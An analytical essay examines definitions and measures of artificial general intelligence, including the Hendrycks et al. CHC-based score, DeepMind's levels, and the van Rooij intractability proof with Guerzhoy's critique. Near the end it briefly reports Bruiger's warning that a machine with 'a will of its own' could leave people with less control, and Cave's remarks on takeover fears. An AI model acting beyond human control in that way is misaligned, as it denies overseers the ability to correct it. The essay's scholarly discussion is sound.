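LeCun made a broader complaint on a podcast in late 2025, saying that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that the concept is "complete BS". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use "general" to mean "human-level", although human intelligence is highly specialised. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they cannot hold a large tree of possible moves in memory. He thinks people's sense that their own intelligence is general is an illusion.

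Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that a general system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and today's large AI models come close to being such systems. He also used the chess example to support his own case, noting that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that had evolved for hunting and gathering.

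The first part of this reply is rather weak because of the phrase "enough time, memory and data". A home computer from the 1980s, given unlimited storage and time, could run any learning program ever written, yet nobody thinks it was generally intelligent. Goldfeder and colleagues make the related point that even if brains are general in this idealised sense, real people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

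That is true of every finite system, so it cannot show that all finite systems are equally narrow. Legg and Hutter noted that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it. This difference in generality remains even if Kasparov is hopeless at most problems a mathematician could write down. LeCun has a good case that humans are nowhere near the top of the scale, but Legg and Hutter suspected as much in 2007 and didn't conclude that there was no scale. Hassabis's remark about chess and airliners is better than his point about computability, because it concerns what people have learned to do with their limited brains.

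Hassabis and LeCun disagree less about the state of the technology than their quarrel suggests. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that Hassabis had called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and that LeCun also doubted that large language models would lead to human-level intelligence.

Alison Gopnik's denial of general intelligence rests instead on trade-offs between abilities. If a young child does better where the rules keep changing and an adult does better where long-term planning helps, they are like agents A and B. A weighted sum can still rank them, but the ranking depends on the weights. Leike and Hutter's result supports Gopnik if she means that nothing about minds determines a single correct ranking, but the formula is a counterexample if she means that no ranking makes sense.

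A milder form of the trade-off matters more to engineers. An agent with the highest average score over all environments may be a poor choice for a particular one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of self-driving cars. Passengers would prefer a car controlled by Google's system, which had extensive built-in knowledge of roads, to one controlled by AIXI, which would start with none.

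### A replacement for AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to accept specialisation and stop pursuing AGI. They think a useful goal has to be feasible, consistent and measurable, and they find that every definition of AGI they examine fails at least one of these tests. They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead. A system has it if it can *learn* to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast the system learns new skills. Their view is close to that of François Chollet, an AI researcher who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, but they object to his calling it general.

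Measuring how fast a system learns, rather than what it can already do, is sensible because nobody can list every task in advance. It differs less from Legg and Hutter's approach than it seems to, since an agent in their formula also has to learn each environment as it goes and loses reward while it is learning. The new measure also needs weights, as the old one did. If one system learns chess in an hour and Chinese in a year, and another takes a month over each, somebody has to decide how much each subject matters before calling either the faster learner. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the tasks outside the human range to those with "utility", but they say that they haven't defined utility and leave others to debate it, so the ranking still depends on an open question.

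Their target is also at least as ambitious as the one they reject. A system that could learn to beat people at everything people do would be closer to I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine than to most versions of AGI. They may still be right that the best way to get there is to build a set of specialized systems, and they cite AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, to show what focusing on one task can achieve. But they concede that training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks have something in common, and it would take experiments to find out how often real tasks do.

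### Saying which tasks

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from similar ideas. He argues that "this system is AGI" is neither true nor false until the speaker specifies a set of tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them, and what resources the system may use. He calls it a "category error" to forecast that AGI will arrive by a certain year without giving those details.

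The core of this is right, and the toy calculation is an example of it, but some of his supporting theorems prove less than he claims. To show that a system can count as AGI under one mix of tasks and not under another, he compares a mix made up entirely of one task the system can do with a mix made up entirely of one it does less well. Nobody would call success at a single task general. He also says that an "arbitrarily small" change in the mix can stop a system from counting as AGI, but his proof requires the new share of impossible tasks to be larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If the definition allows failure on 5 per cent of tasks, a system that never failed before still counts as AGI after a change that makes 1 per cent of them impossible.

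Majumdar's last argument bears on Good's intelligence explosion. Rice's theorem implies that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has some given kind of behaviour. Majumdar infers that no AI system can reliably certify that it, or a successor it has designed, is AGI, so plans for self-improvement that rely on such certificates are ill-posed. Even if that is right, Good's argument doesn't need certificates. Farmers improved cattle for centuries by breeding from the best animals, and a machine could likewise test its successors and keep the better ones. Majumdar allows that a system might improve on the tasks it observes.

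One of his simpler theorems suggests a way around the problem he raises. He proves that, for a finite list of tasks, a system's average score under the least favourable weighting equals its score on its worst task. So a system that passes every task on the list passes under any weighting. A company that promises a machine better than any person at every task on a published list has therefore set a definite goal, however hard it may be to achieve. If it promises only "most" tasks, or "a wide range" of them, it must still specify which ones and how much each counts.

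## Scoring AI systems against a theory of human abilities

Legg and Hutter tried to define intelligence without mentioning people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) instead requires a system to at least equal "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" before it counts as AGI. The thirty-three researchers who wrote it include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of language models, so the definition appeals to people who disagree about a lot else. To score systems against this standard, they used the theory that psychologists use to design intelligence tests.

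### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The general factor, g, dates from 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's results and found that those who did well in one area tended to do well in others, even in areas as different as French and musical pitch. Psychologists have since found such correlations in almost every collection of mental tests. A person's g is the single number that best accounts for them.

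Psychologists extract such numbers by factor analysis. Suppose a few hundred people take four tests: vocabulary, general knowledge, rotating shapes in the head, and copying patterns with blocks. People who do well on one of the first two tests tend to do well on the other, and the same is true of the last two. The two pairs are also correlated with each other, but more weakly. An analyst can summarise these correlations with a verbal ability, a spatial ability, and a general factor that accounts for the link between the two pairs. The calculation uses only the correlations, so it doesn't show which mental processes produce the scores.

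The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC) sorts the results of about a century of such studies into three levels, which Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) describe in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*. The bottom level contains more than eighty narrow abilities, such as remembering a list of words. The middle level contains sixteen broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and the knowledge they have built up through experience. The top level is g. John Horn, one of the three psychologists the theory is named after, did not believe in g, but most designers of intelligence tests now follow the theory at least loosely.

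### Ten domains and two scores

Hendrycks and colleagues built ten domains out of the broad abilities. They left out smell, touch and bodily movement because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its "actuators or sensors", and they also left out specialist professional knowledge. Each domain is worth ten points, and a system that scores all hundred counts as AGI.

Within a domain, the points are divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning has two points for deduction, four for working out a hidden rule, two for understanding what other people know, one for planning and one for adapting to feedback. One question about other people's knowledge is whether a shopper who picks up a can of mouldy crisps is likely to be aware of the mould. To earn the adaptation point, a system has to sort cards by an unstated rule, learning only whether each choice was right. GPT-5, which OpenAI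 released in August 2025, scored seven out of ten, with full marks for deduction, planning and understanding what others know, half marks for hidden rules and none for adaptation.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, and any person can then grade a system on them using the best tests available. This makes it harder for a company to raise its system's score by training on a known set of questions. It also means that two graders can reach different totals, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

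| Domain (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

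Ten of the thirty points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from sight and hearing, both of which the tested version of GPT-4 lacked. Thirteen came from mathematics and reasoning. Neither model scored anything for storing long-term memories. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, explain that developers freeze a model after training, so it starts each new session without having learned anything from the last one. (Khoja also co-wrote the definition.) A model can keep a long document or conversation in its working memory, but they regard this as a workaround that becomes impractical over weeks or months.

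The scores do give engineers some guidance, which a coherent aim has to do. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, including those in vision and hearing, but thought that memory storage would need a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024. Khoja gave a 50 per cent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030.

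The figure of 57 isn't a reliable score for the best current systems, because in August 2026 the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Jolakoski and colleagues, writing in September 2026, used the GPT-5 figures to represent frontier AI because there were no newer ones. A measure that isn't updated for a year isn't much help in tracking a technology that changes every few months, and hand grading probably slows updates.

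The scale also stops at 100, so a company that aims to exceed human intelligence cannot use it to measure progress beyond the human level. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so a successor that proved famous open conjectures would gain nothing in that domain. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately, in nearly the same words as Bostrom, and did not intend their score to measure it.

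A full score is also not necessary for what most people would call general intelligence. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child, earned a university degree and wrote a dozen books, but she would have missed most of the twenty points for visual and auditory processing. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered every dimension they test, which takes more than a college degree, so their "well-educated adult" is unusually accomplished.

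### Averages and bottlenecks

A system that scores 90 per cent in nine domains and 0 in the tenth averages 81 per cent, the same as a system that scores 81 in every domain. If the missing domain is memory storage, the first system would be highly capable but would have to be taught the job again every day. Hendrycks and colleagues give almost the same example and recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

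The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, treats the two systems differently. The even system still gets 81, but the uneven one gets 0 because its zero in one domain makes the whole product zero. This penalty is severe and strangely sensitive to small changes. If the uneven system improves from 0 to 1 per cent in its worst domain, its geometric mean jumps to 57, although hardly anyone would notice the difference in use.

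Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a compromise by using a family of averages whose exponent controls how far strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary average, 0 gives the geometric mean, and −1 gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes weak domains even more. His final score is the average over all exponents from −1 to 1. By "coherence" he means evenness across abilities, not whether AGI is a coherent aim.

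| | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Fourati's final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 24 |

Fourati used an earlier set of figures, in which GPT-5 had 58 points instead of 57. GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0, because it scored 0 for memory storage. It gets 16 because Fourati replaces every zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formulas from breaking down. The size of that number affects the results a good deal. If he had used 1 per cent, the geometric mean would have been 39 and the final score about 36.

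Fourati argues that a score of 24 is more realistic than 58 because it is closer to GPT-5's results on some difficult reasoning tests, where it scored between 10 and 18 per cent. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no fixed relation to each other, and a harder test could have given a result of 2 per cent. His better argument is that abilities depend on one another. People with poor working memory reason less well, for example, so a serious weakness in one ability limits others. This is a good reason to penalise unevenness, but it doesn't establish how large the penalty should be.

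Other choices also change the total score. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also takes its domains from CHC, but gives half the total weight to sensing and movement, so a perfect intellect without a body would score 50. Jolakoski and colleagues compressed the ten domains into two and compared GPT-5 with a human baseline. The model scored 54 per cent of the human level with the memory domains included and 72 per cent without them.

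A system with full marks in every domain scores 100 on the ordinary average, the geometric mean and any set of weights, for the reason that emerged from Majumdar's theorem about finite lists of tasks. So Hendrycks and colleagues have defined a fairly clear goal, but not how to measure progress towards it. Khoja and Hiscott wrote that GPT-5 was "roughly halfway to AGI", but a point for calculus and a point for remembering last week's conversation are not equal amounts of progress. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* makes this complaint about AI forecasts generally. To talk of steady increases in intelligence, one needs a scale on which equal steps are equal amounts, and nobody has shown that there is one.

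### DeepMind's levels and profiles

Google DeepMind has tried twice to compare AI with people. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues separated how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do. On their performance scale, a "competent" system does at least as well as the median adult who has the relevant skill, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one beats everyone. They rated ChatGPT "emerging", the lowest level, as a general system but "competent" at a few tasks such as simple programming.

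These steps continue past the human level, unlike the score out of a hundred. But a system had to perform at a given level on "most" cognitive tasks to reach that level overall, and Morris and colleagues didn't list the tasks.

In a framework published in 2026, Burnell and colleagues try to set out which abilities should be scored. Their ten faculties partly overlap with the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues. Attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking) are each separate faculties. Burnell and colleagues would report speed separately from the ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

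The new framework also compares AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, whereas *Levels of AGI* used people with the relevant skill. For specialised skills this is a much lower bar. Most adults in Britain can't read Japanese at all, so a system that knew a few dozen characters would beat the median British adult but come near the bottom among readers of Japanese.

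Burnell and colleagues would give an AI system and the human sample the same private tasks, with the same instructions and access to tools. A system below the human median on any faculty would probably struggle with some everyday work. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would match almost anyone in the sample. The researchers would still want further checks, because no sample contains every human ability. They illustrate the profiles with imaginary systems and give no results for real ones.

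Reporting a profile avoids averaging across faculties, but evaluators still have to combine results within each one. A memory score, for example, has to combine results for facts, events, skills and intentions before it can be compared with a person's. Burnell and colleagues say there are many ways to do this. Percentiles can also mislead when people hardly differ. Nearly every healthy adult can say what they did this morning, so a system slightly worse at this than almost everyone gets the same percentile as one that can't do it at all.

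The two groups also disagree about testing AI systems with tools. Hendrycks and colleagues think web search can hide a model's poor memory. Burnell and colleagues prefer to assess the whole system with its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and users never interact with the model alone. They acknowledge that a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching once the system can look up the answers. Which result matters depends on the purpose of the assessment. A man with amnesia who writes everything in a notebook may still manage his affairs well, which is relevant to an employer, but someone studying his brain would need to know that his memory is poor.

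Good tests are scarce for about half of the faculties. @IT's *AGIはどうすれば実現するのか？* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a public competition that DeepMind launched to find good tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions (such as planning and self-control) and social cognition. Results were due in June 2026.

### Whether a theory of people describes machines

CHC is a theory of how people differ from one another, which makes it less suitable as a list of what a mind needs. Having two legs matters for walking, but a study of ordinary pedestrians would find no correlation between number of legs and walking speed, because nearly all of them have two. Similarly, factor analysis cannot detect an ability that everyone in the sample has to the same degree, and machines may lack exactly those abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues partly made up for this by adding tasks with machines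 in mind. Four of their points are for not inventing facts, which designers of ordinary intelligence tests have little reason to check.

*AI Evaluation* (2014) offers some support for using the theory anyway. It notes that the chapters of an AI textbook, on topics such as reasoning, learning, perception and language, roughly match CHC's broad abilities. Engineers trying to build useful machines therefore arrived at a similar list, but they may have done so because they too were thinking of people.

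The harder problem is construct validity, which milestones such as winning at chess turned out to lack. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote, "Intelligence is what the tests test." He meant it as a starting point for research, and psychologists have since gathered evidence that the tests measure more than skill at taking them. Scores predict school grades and, less strongly, performance at work. But all of this evidence comes from people, so a test could have excellent construct validity for them and very little for a machine that gets its answers in some other way.

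A well-known case is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people choose the missing pattern in a grid. Psychologists value it as a measure of reasoning because sighted people can all see the patterns, so differences in their scores come mostly from how well they work out the rule. Khoja and Hiscott report that AI models did worse than most people when the puzzles were images. Given written descriptions of the same puzzles, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. So the image version tested the models' visual perception more than their reasoning. Part of GPT-5's score for finding hidden rules may also reflect perception more than reasoning.

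A machine may also do well on a test for reasons that have nothing to do with intelligence. An ordinary adult can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, and people who can repeat more tend to reason better, but a cheap voice recorder can repeat thousands. Reaction time, for which Hendrycks and colleagues award two points, has a similar problem. Psychologists took an interest in it because it correlates modestly with other mental abilities in people, but even a burglar alarm reacts faster than a person can.

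Researchers can test whether these correlations hold for machines by treating AI models like people taking a battery of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that most of the debate about general intelligence in AI has not referred to the psychologists' work, but a few studies have made the comparison. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the results of 591 language models on twelve tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and a general factor accounted for much of the pattern. Larger models scored higher on this factor, with diminishing returns. But in 2023 Ryan Burnell, who later led the DeepMind framework, and three colleagues had found that three factors fitted their data on 29 models and 27 tasks better than one. They labelled the factors reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

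A general factor among AI models shows that their abilities improve together, but not that the cause is the same as in people. Psychologists don't agree on the cause in people. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway argue that human test scores correlate because different tests draw on overlapping mental processes rather than on a single general ability. Among AI models, the correlation could also come from spending, since a company that spends more on computing power and data usually gets a model that is better at almost everything. Ilić and Gignac left open whether they had found intelligence or only achievement, in the way that exam results can reflect how much a student has studied.

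The two-legs problem applies here as well. If every model scores zero for storing long-term memories, that shared weakness has no effect on the correlations, and the models could still have a strong general factor. A general factor is evidence about how the systems in a group differ, and even a group of narrow systems can have one.

Better evidence would show that a machine's score in a faculty predicts its performance on real tasks that depend on that faculty. Burnell and colleagues expect this, because a system that can't plan should struggle with long projects, but they say researchers still have to demonstrate it. Until then, we can reliably infer from a machine's score on a human test that it can pass that test, but we can infer much less about what else it can do.

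### Values in the word "intelligence"

Some critics think better statistics would not solve the problem, because "intelligence" is partly a term of praise. Like "brave", which describes how someone acts in danger and also commends it, "intelligence" is what philosophers call a thick concept. On this argument, deciding which abilities count as intelligence also means deciding which are worth having. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and Leif Hancox-Li apply this argument to IQ tests and AI benchmarks in *Making Intelligence* (2023). They conclude that no test of intelligence can be value-neutral, and that designers should write down the values behind their choices. In *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), they and Andrew Smart make a similar case about definitions of AGI, which they think present political choices as technical ones.

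In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), Stephen Cave argues that people in power used claims about superior intelligence to justify ruling over women and colonised peoples, and later to defend eugenics. He suspects that the habit of linking intelligence with the right to rule still affects thinking about AI, including the fear that a superintelligent machine would naturally take over. This may explain why the fear comes easily to some people, but it doesn't show that the fear is mistaken.

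The scoring scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues contains many such choices. Calculus is worth two points, rhythm one, and a sense of smell none. The sample questions on general knowledge include who is president of the United States and what the American civil rights movement was trying to achieve. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral, and that other weights would be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates these decisions from the theory. Psychologists developed CHC without any thought of judging AI, but whoever chose how to adapt the tests, how to weight them and what score counts as AGI should disclose those choices.

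Psychologists have good evidence that the general factor of human intelligence, g, hardly depends on which tests they use to measure it, provided that each battery of tests is varied enough. Wendy Johnson, Thomas Bouchard and colleagues gave three different batteries to the same 436 adults and extracted a general factor from each, and the three factors were almost perfectly correlated. In *The g Factor* (1998), Arthur Jensen, one of g's most prominent and most controversial defenders, proposed that scientists drop the word "intelligence" altogether, because psychologists would never agree on what it means, and study g, which they can calculate.

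That answer doesn't apply to the AGI score. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't calculate g for GPT-5. They added up ten domains with equal weights, which they chose "to prioritize breadth". The results of Fourati and of Jolakoski and colleagues show that other choices lead to very different totals.

A measure that depends on value judgements can still be useful. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that values can legitimately guide research as long as they don't settle its conclusions in advance. Statisticians who measure inflation have to decide which goods to include and how much weight to give each, and governments still find the result useful. But the statisticians can base those weights on what households spend. An AGI score has no equivalent source of weights unless its designers say what they want the machine for.

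## A disputed proof that human-like AI cannot be learned from data

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that training a system on examples of human behaviour cannot produce human-like thinking in any realistic amount of time. The best-known AI companies train their systems on huge collections of human writing, so the proof, if correct, counts against the main method in use.

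Van Rooij and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that thinking is a kind of computation. They therefore allow, unlike Hubert Dreyfus, that a program with a human-like mind could exist, but they deny that anyone could find it.

### What "intractable" means

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how fast the work grows as the problem gets bigger. Adding two numbers takes one pass through the digits, so doubling their length roughly doubles the work. A problem is tractable if some method can solve it with work that stays below a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.

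Suppose a host is deciding which friends to invite to dinner, and has a list of conditions such as "invite Ann or Bob, or leave out Carol". She can quickly check any one guest list against the conditions. But each extra friend doubles the number of possible lists, so trying them all leads to the combinatorial explosion Lighthill described. Cleverer methods exist, but on some sets of conditions the time they need still explodes as the number of friends grows.

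Mathematicians call this puzzle satisfiability. It is NP-hard, which means a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose answers are quick to check. Nobody has proved that no such method exists, but most computer scientists are confident that none does, and they assume this when they call an NP-hard problem intractable.

### The learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can repeatedly sample human behaviour. Each sample pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Ingenia also knows that a suitable program exists.

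The task, which they name AI-by-Learning, is to find that program or one roughly as good. Ingenia starts with the source of examples and a limit, K, on the program's length, and has to produce a program A, no longer than K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation and n is the number of bits needed to describe one. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the subset that a person might show in situation s. The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like. The fraction on the right is the probability that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like, and ε(n) is the margin by which the left side must exceed that fraction.

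The margin over chance can be tiny, and it may shrink as situations become more complex, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Suppose ten out of a thousand possible behaviours are human-like, so a random choice would be right 1 per cent of the time. If situations take 100 digits to describe (n = 100) and the margin is 1/n², a program that was right 1.01 per cent of the time would pass. Ingenia's method needs only a similarly small chance of finding such a program.

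### How the proof works

The proof borrows a result about another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which van Rooij and colleagues admit is "somewhat unnatural". Someone receives samples, each a string of binary digits followed by one more binary digit, and must determine whether a short, fast program predicts the last digit perfectly or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

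This sounds easy because the two cases are so different. But data can look random even when a simple rule produced them, as a well-encrypted message does to anyone without the key. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose there were a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each string as a "situation" and the last digit as the "behaviour", and keep the same limit on program length.
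3. Test the resulting program on fresh samples. Repeat the whole procedure many times and keep the program that does best.
4. If a perfect short program exists, at least one run will almost certainly have found a program that beats chance. If none exists, no run can have found one. The best program's score therefore reveals which case is the true one.
5. That would be a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which is intractable. So there is no fast method for AI-by-Learning.

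### From the theorem to "decoys"

Van Rooij and colleagues draw much larger conclusions from this theorem. They say it refutes claims that AGI is inevitable. They also say any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks like a mind but isn't like one. They extend this argument to single abilities such as language and reasoning, because people use each in an unlimited range of situations. They argue that building a mind in pieces wouldn't help, since anyone who could make and join the pieces quickly would have a fast method for building the whole.

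They know that existing systems often seem human-like, but reply that anyone who thinks so is "not testing it critically enough". Stricter tests often do expose failures that casual use misses. But applied to every case, the reply makes their view very hard to refute, because they can dismiss any test a machine passes as too lenient.

The range of human situations is enormous. If each word of a conversation could be any of a thousand, there would be 10^60 possible conversations of only twenty words, and no machine could store a reply to each. But people don't store replies either, and a rule that is easy to learn can cover a huge number of cases.

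The low bar in the definition also makes the larger conclusions harder to defend. Van Rooij and colleagues write that existing systems fail to meet even that standard. Yet a language model given the first half of an ordinary sentence usually finishes it as a person might, which a random string of letters almost never does. They could answer that the theorem concerns every kind of human situation, and that the model's advantage over chance will vanish as situations become more complex. That prediction about human behaviour might be true, but the theorem supports it only if human data are as hard to learn from as the data in the proof.

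Even then, the argument has a gap, because NP-hardness describes how the work grows with the size of the problem, not how much work a given size takes. If the work doubled with every extra thousand digits, it would eventually become unmanageable, but going from one thousand digits to six thousand would multiply it by only 32.

### Guerzhoy's reply

The most direct criticism of the proof concerns its second step. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that van Rooij and colleagues use the symbol 𝒟 in their explanation to mean the source of examples of human behaviour, but in the proof to mean any source of data that a fast program could generate. A method that learns well from people might fail on the strange data in Perfect-vs-Chance, and that failure would not be evidence about how well it learns from people.

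Guerzhoy agrees that the proof works if the data can come from any such source. But then it shows only that some rules are too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy shows the problem by applying the proof to a different task. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image-recognition systems. If one replaces "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", every step of the proof still holds, so it would seem to show that no machine can learn to label the photographs. Yet a neural network learned to do so quite well in 2012. To rule out luck as the explanation, Guerzhoy adds a simpler example, learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. That rule is trivial to learn, even though the number of possible pictures just 100 pixels square, with 256 shades of grey, has more than 24,000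 digits.

To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that this particular source of data is hard to learn from. That requires a precise definition of "human-like". Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. Some of it is obvious, such as the fact that chess players mostly make legal moves and people who write English mostly follow its grammar, but nobody has a mathematical description of all of it.

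Guerzhoy considers a possible repair to the proof, which is that people can carry out algorithms, including ones that encrypt messages, so human behaviour may contain some unlearnable data. He replies that people usually do such work with pen and paper, and the rule may become much easier to learn if the data include their written steps. If the data leave out both the steps and the secret key, no machine can predict the encrypted message, but neither can another person, so this failure would hardly count against a claim to human-level intelligence.

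According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij answers that the proof doesn't allow completely arbitrary data, because a fast program must be able to generate the data. This restriction is reasonable if human thinking is a fast computation. But it doesn't fill the gap, because it still allows data that no person would produce, such as the output of a cryptographic hash function, which is designed so that nobody can work out the input from the output.

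Van Rooij and Guest, who co-wrote the proof, restate its conclusion even more strongly in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, writing that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI" through machine learning. They don't cite Guerzhoy or address his objection. Until someone answers that objection, the theorem gives no good reason to think that AGI is out of reach. Guerzhoy doesn't claim the opposite, since nobody has shown that human behaviour is easy to learn either.

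### Why hard problems are often easy in practice

No fast method solves *every* case of an NP-hard problem, but the usual cases may be easier. Guerzhoy's example is satisfiability. If each of the host's conditions mentions only two friends, a fast method always works, however many friends she has. Engineers who check computer chip designs also solve satisfiability problems with huge numbers of variables, because the conditions from real chips have regularities that a program can exploit.

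Neural networks are another example. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that finding settings that make a network fit any given set of examples is NP-hard, even for a network of three artificial neurons. Engineers now train networks with billions of settings. They need only good settings, not the best ones, and large networks seem to have a great many good ones. Nobody has a complete theory of why training finds them so reliably.

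Part of the explanation is inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to prefer some rules over others. Suppose a machine has to predict someone's decision from the answers to twenty yes-or-no questions. There are just over a million combinations of answers, and if the rule could be anything, the machine would need an example of every combination. But if it assumes that the decision depends on only one of the questions, there are forty possible rules, and ten random examples will usually be enough to identify the right one. When the assumption is false, the same machine learns badly, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply.

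The convolutional network that succeeded on ImageNet applies the same small detectors to every part of a picture. This bias suits photographs, in which an edge or an eye looks much the same wherever it appears. Children may also learn to talk so quickly because they start with a suitable bias, which evolution supplied over a very long time. Engineers might not find an equally good one. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never discover the right biases for AGI, but he knows of no proof that they can't.

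### The argument from living bodies

Some biologists object to AGI for a reason unrelated to how much computation learning requires. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) start from affordances, the opportunities for action that things offer. A chair is for sitting on, but someone might also use it to prop a door open or dry a coat. Nobody can list all its uses in advance. Roli and colleagues infer that no algorithm can deal with affordances, that only organisms can exploit new ones, and that current AI research will therefore never produce true AGI.

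The premise is plausible, but the inference is weak. Nobody can list every possible sum in advance, but a short program can do any of them because it only needs a method for working out the answer. Roli and colleagues need a further premise, that no procedure could work out a new use for a chair from knowledge of chairs, doors and what people want.

Jaeger also argues, in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), that living things can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, and that algorithms are fundamentally different. A bacterium that stops repairing itself dies, so some things are good or bad for the bacterium itself. According to the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), he also sees a fundamental difference in judgement, the ability to tell which problems are worth solving.

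In *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter briefly responds to the claim that a machine's actions do not come from "the historicity of internal organization". The commenter thinks this phrase just means memory, which language models have in the billions of numbers they acquire in training. That is a fair answer if the objection is that machines lack a history. It doesn't answer the argument about goals, because a model can store everything it has learned without having anything at stake.

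In *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, Bruiger (2021) develops this point by arguing that things matter to organisms because they depend on their surroundings to stay alive. A machine without that dependence is a tool, and the intelligence it shows belongs to the people who made it. To build a machine with goals of its own, engineers might have to imitate natural selection, destroying generations of robot bodies. He doubts that this is feasible, but warns that if it is, the resulting machine would have "a will of its own", and people who wanted more control through automation could end up with less.

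However, most definitions of AGI don't require a machine to have its own goals. An accountant with no interest in her client's business can still do the accounts well. Jaeger's point about judgement is harder to dismiss, because deciding which problems deserve attention is part of scientists' and managers' jobs, and a machine that couldn't do it would not match the full range of human abilities. But this is a claim about performance, so researchers could test it by letting a machine choose research questions and seeing whether its choices turn out as well as a scientist's. If the machine did equally well, Jaeger could still say that nothing mattered to it, but he would no longer have an argument against AGI as it is usually defined.

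### What a proof of impossibility would need

Physicists have a good argument that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. They can say precisely what such a machine would have to do, which is give out more energy than it takes in, and the law of conservation of energy rules this out for every design. To make an equally strong argument against AGI, someone would have to specify what the machine must do and then find an obstacle that applies to every way of doing it. That obstacle could not also apply to people, or it would prove that human intelligence is impossible.

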